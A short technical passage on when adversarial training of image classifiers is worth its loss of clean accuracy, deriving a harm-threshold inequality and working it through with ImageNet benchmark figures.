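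For a system that faces per-pixel changes of several steps out of 255, adversarial training is therefore the practical choice, and the builder has to decide whether its protection is worth the lost clean accuracy. Suppose a share $a$ of incoming images are attacked, an undefended network gets all of those wrong, and an error on an attacked image does $k$ times as much harm as an ordinary error. If the defence lowers clean accuracy by Δ and has robust accuracy $R$, it reduces total harm when

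$$\frac{a}{1-a}>\frac{\Delta}{kR}.$$

With VanillaBench's ImageNet averages, Δ is 8.5 points and $R$ is 46.7%. If all errors are equally harmful, the defence reduces total harm once more than about 15% of images are attacked. If a successful attack does ten times the harm of an ordinary error, the threshold falls to about 2%.

$R$ has to be measured on the changes that attackers will actually make. Against $\ell_2$ changes, the older ImageNet network in the table of norms has an $R$ of 1.6%. With the same clean loss and equally harmful errors, attacks would have to make up 84% of images before that network was worth using.
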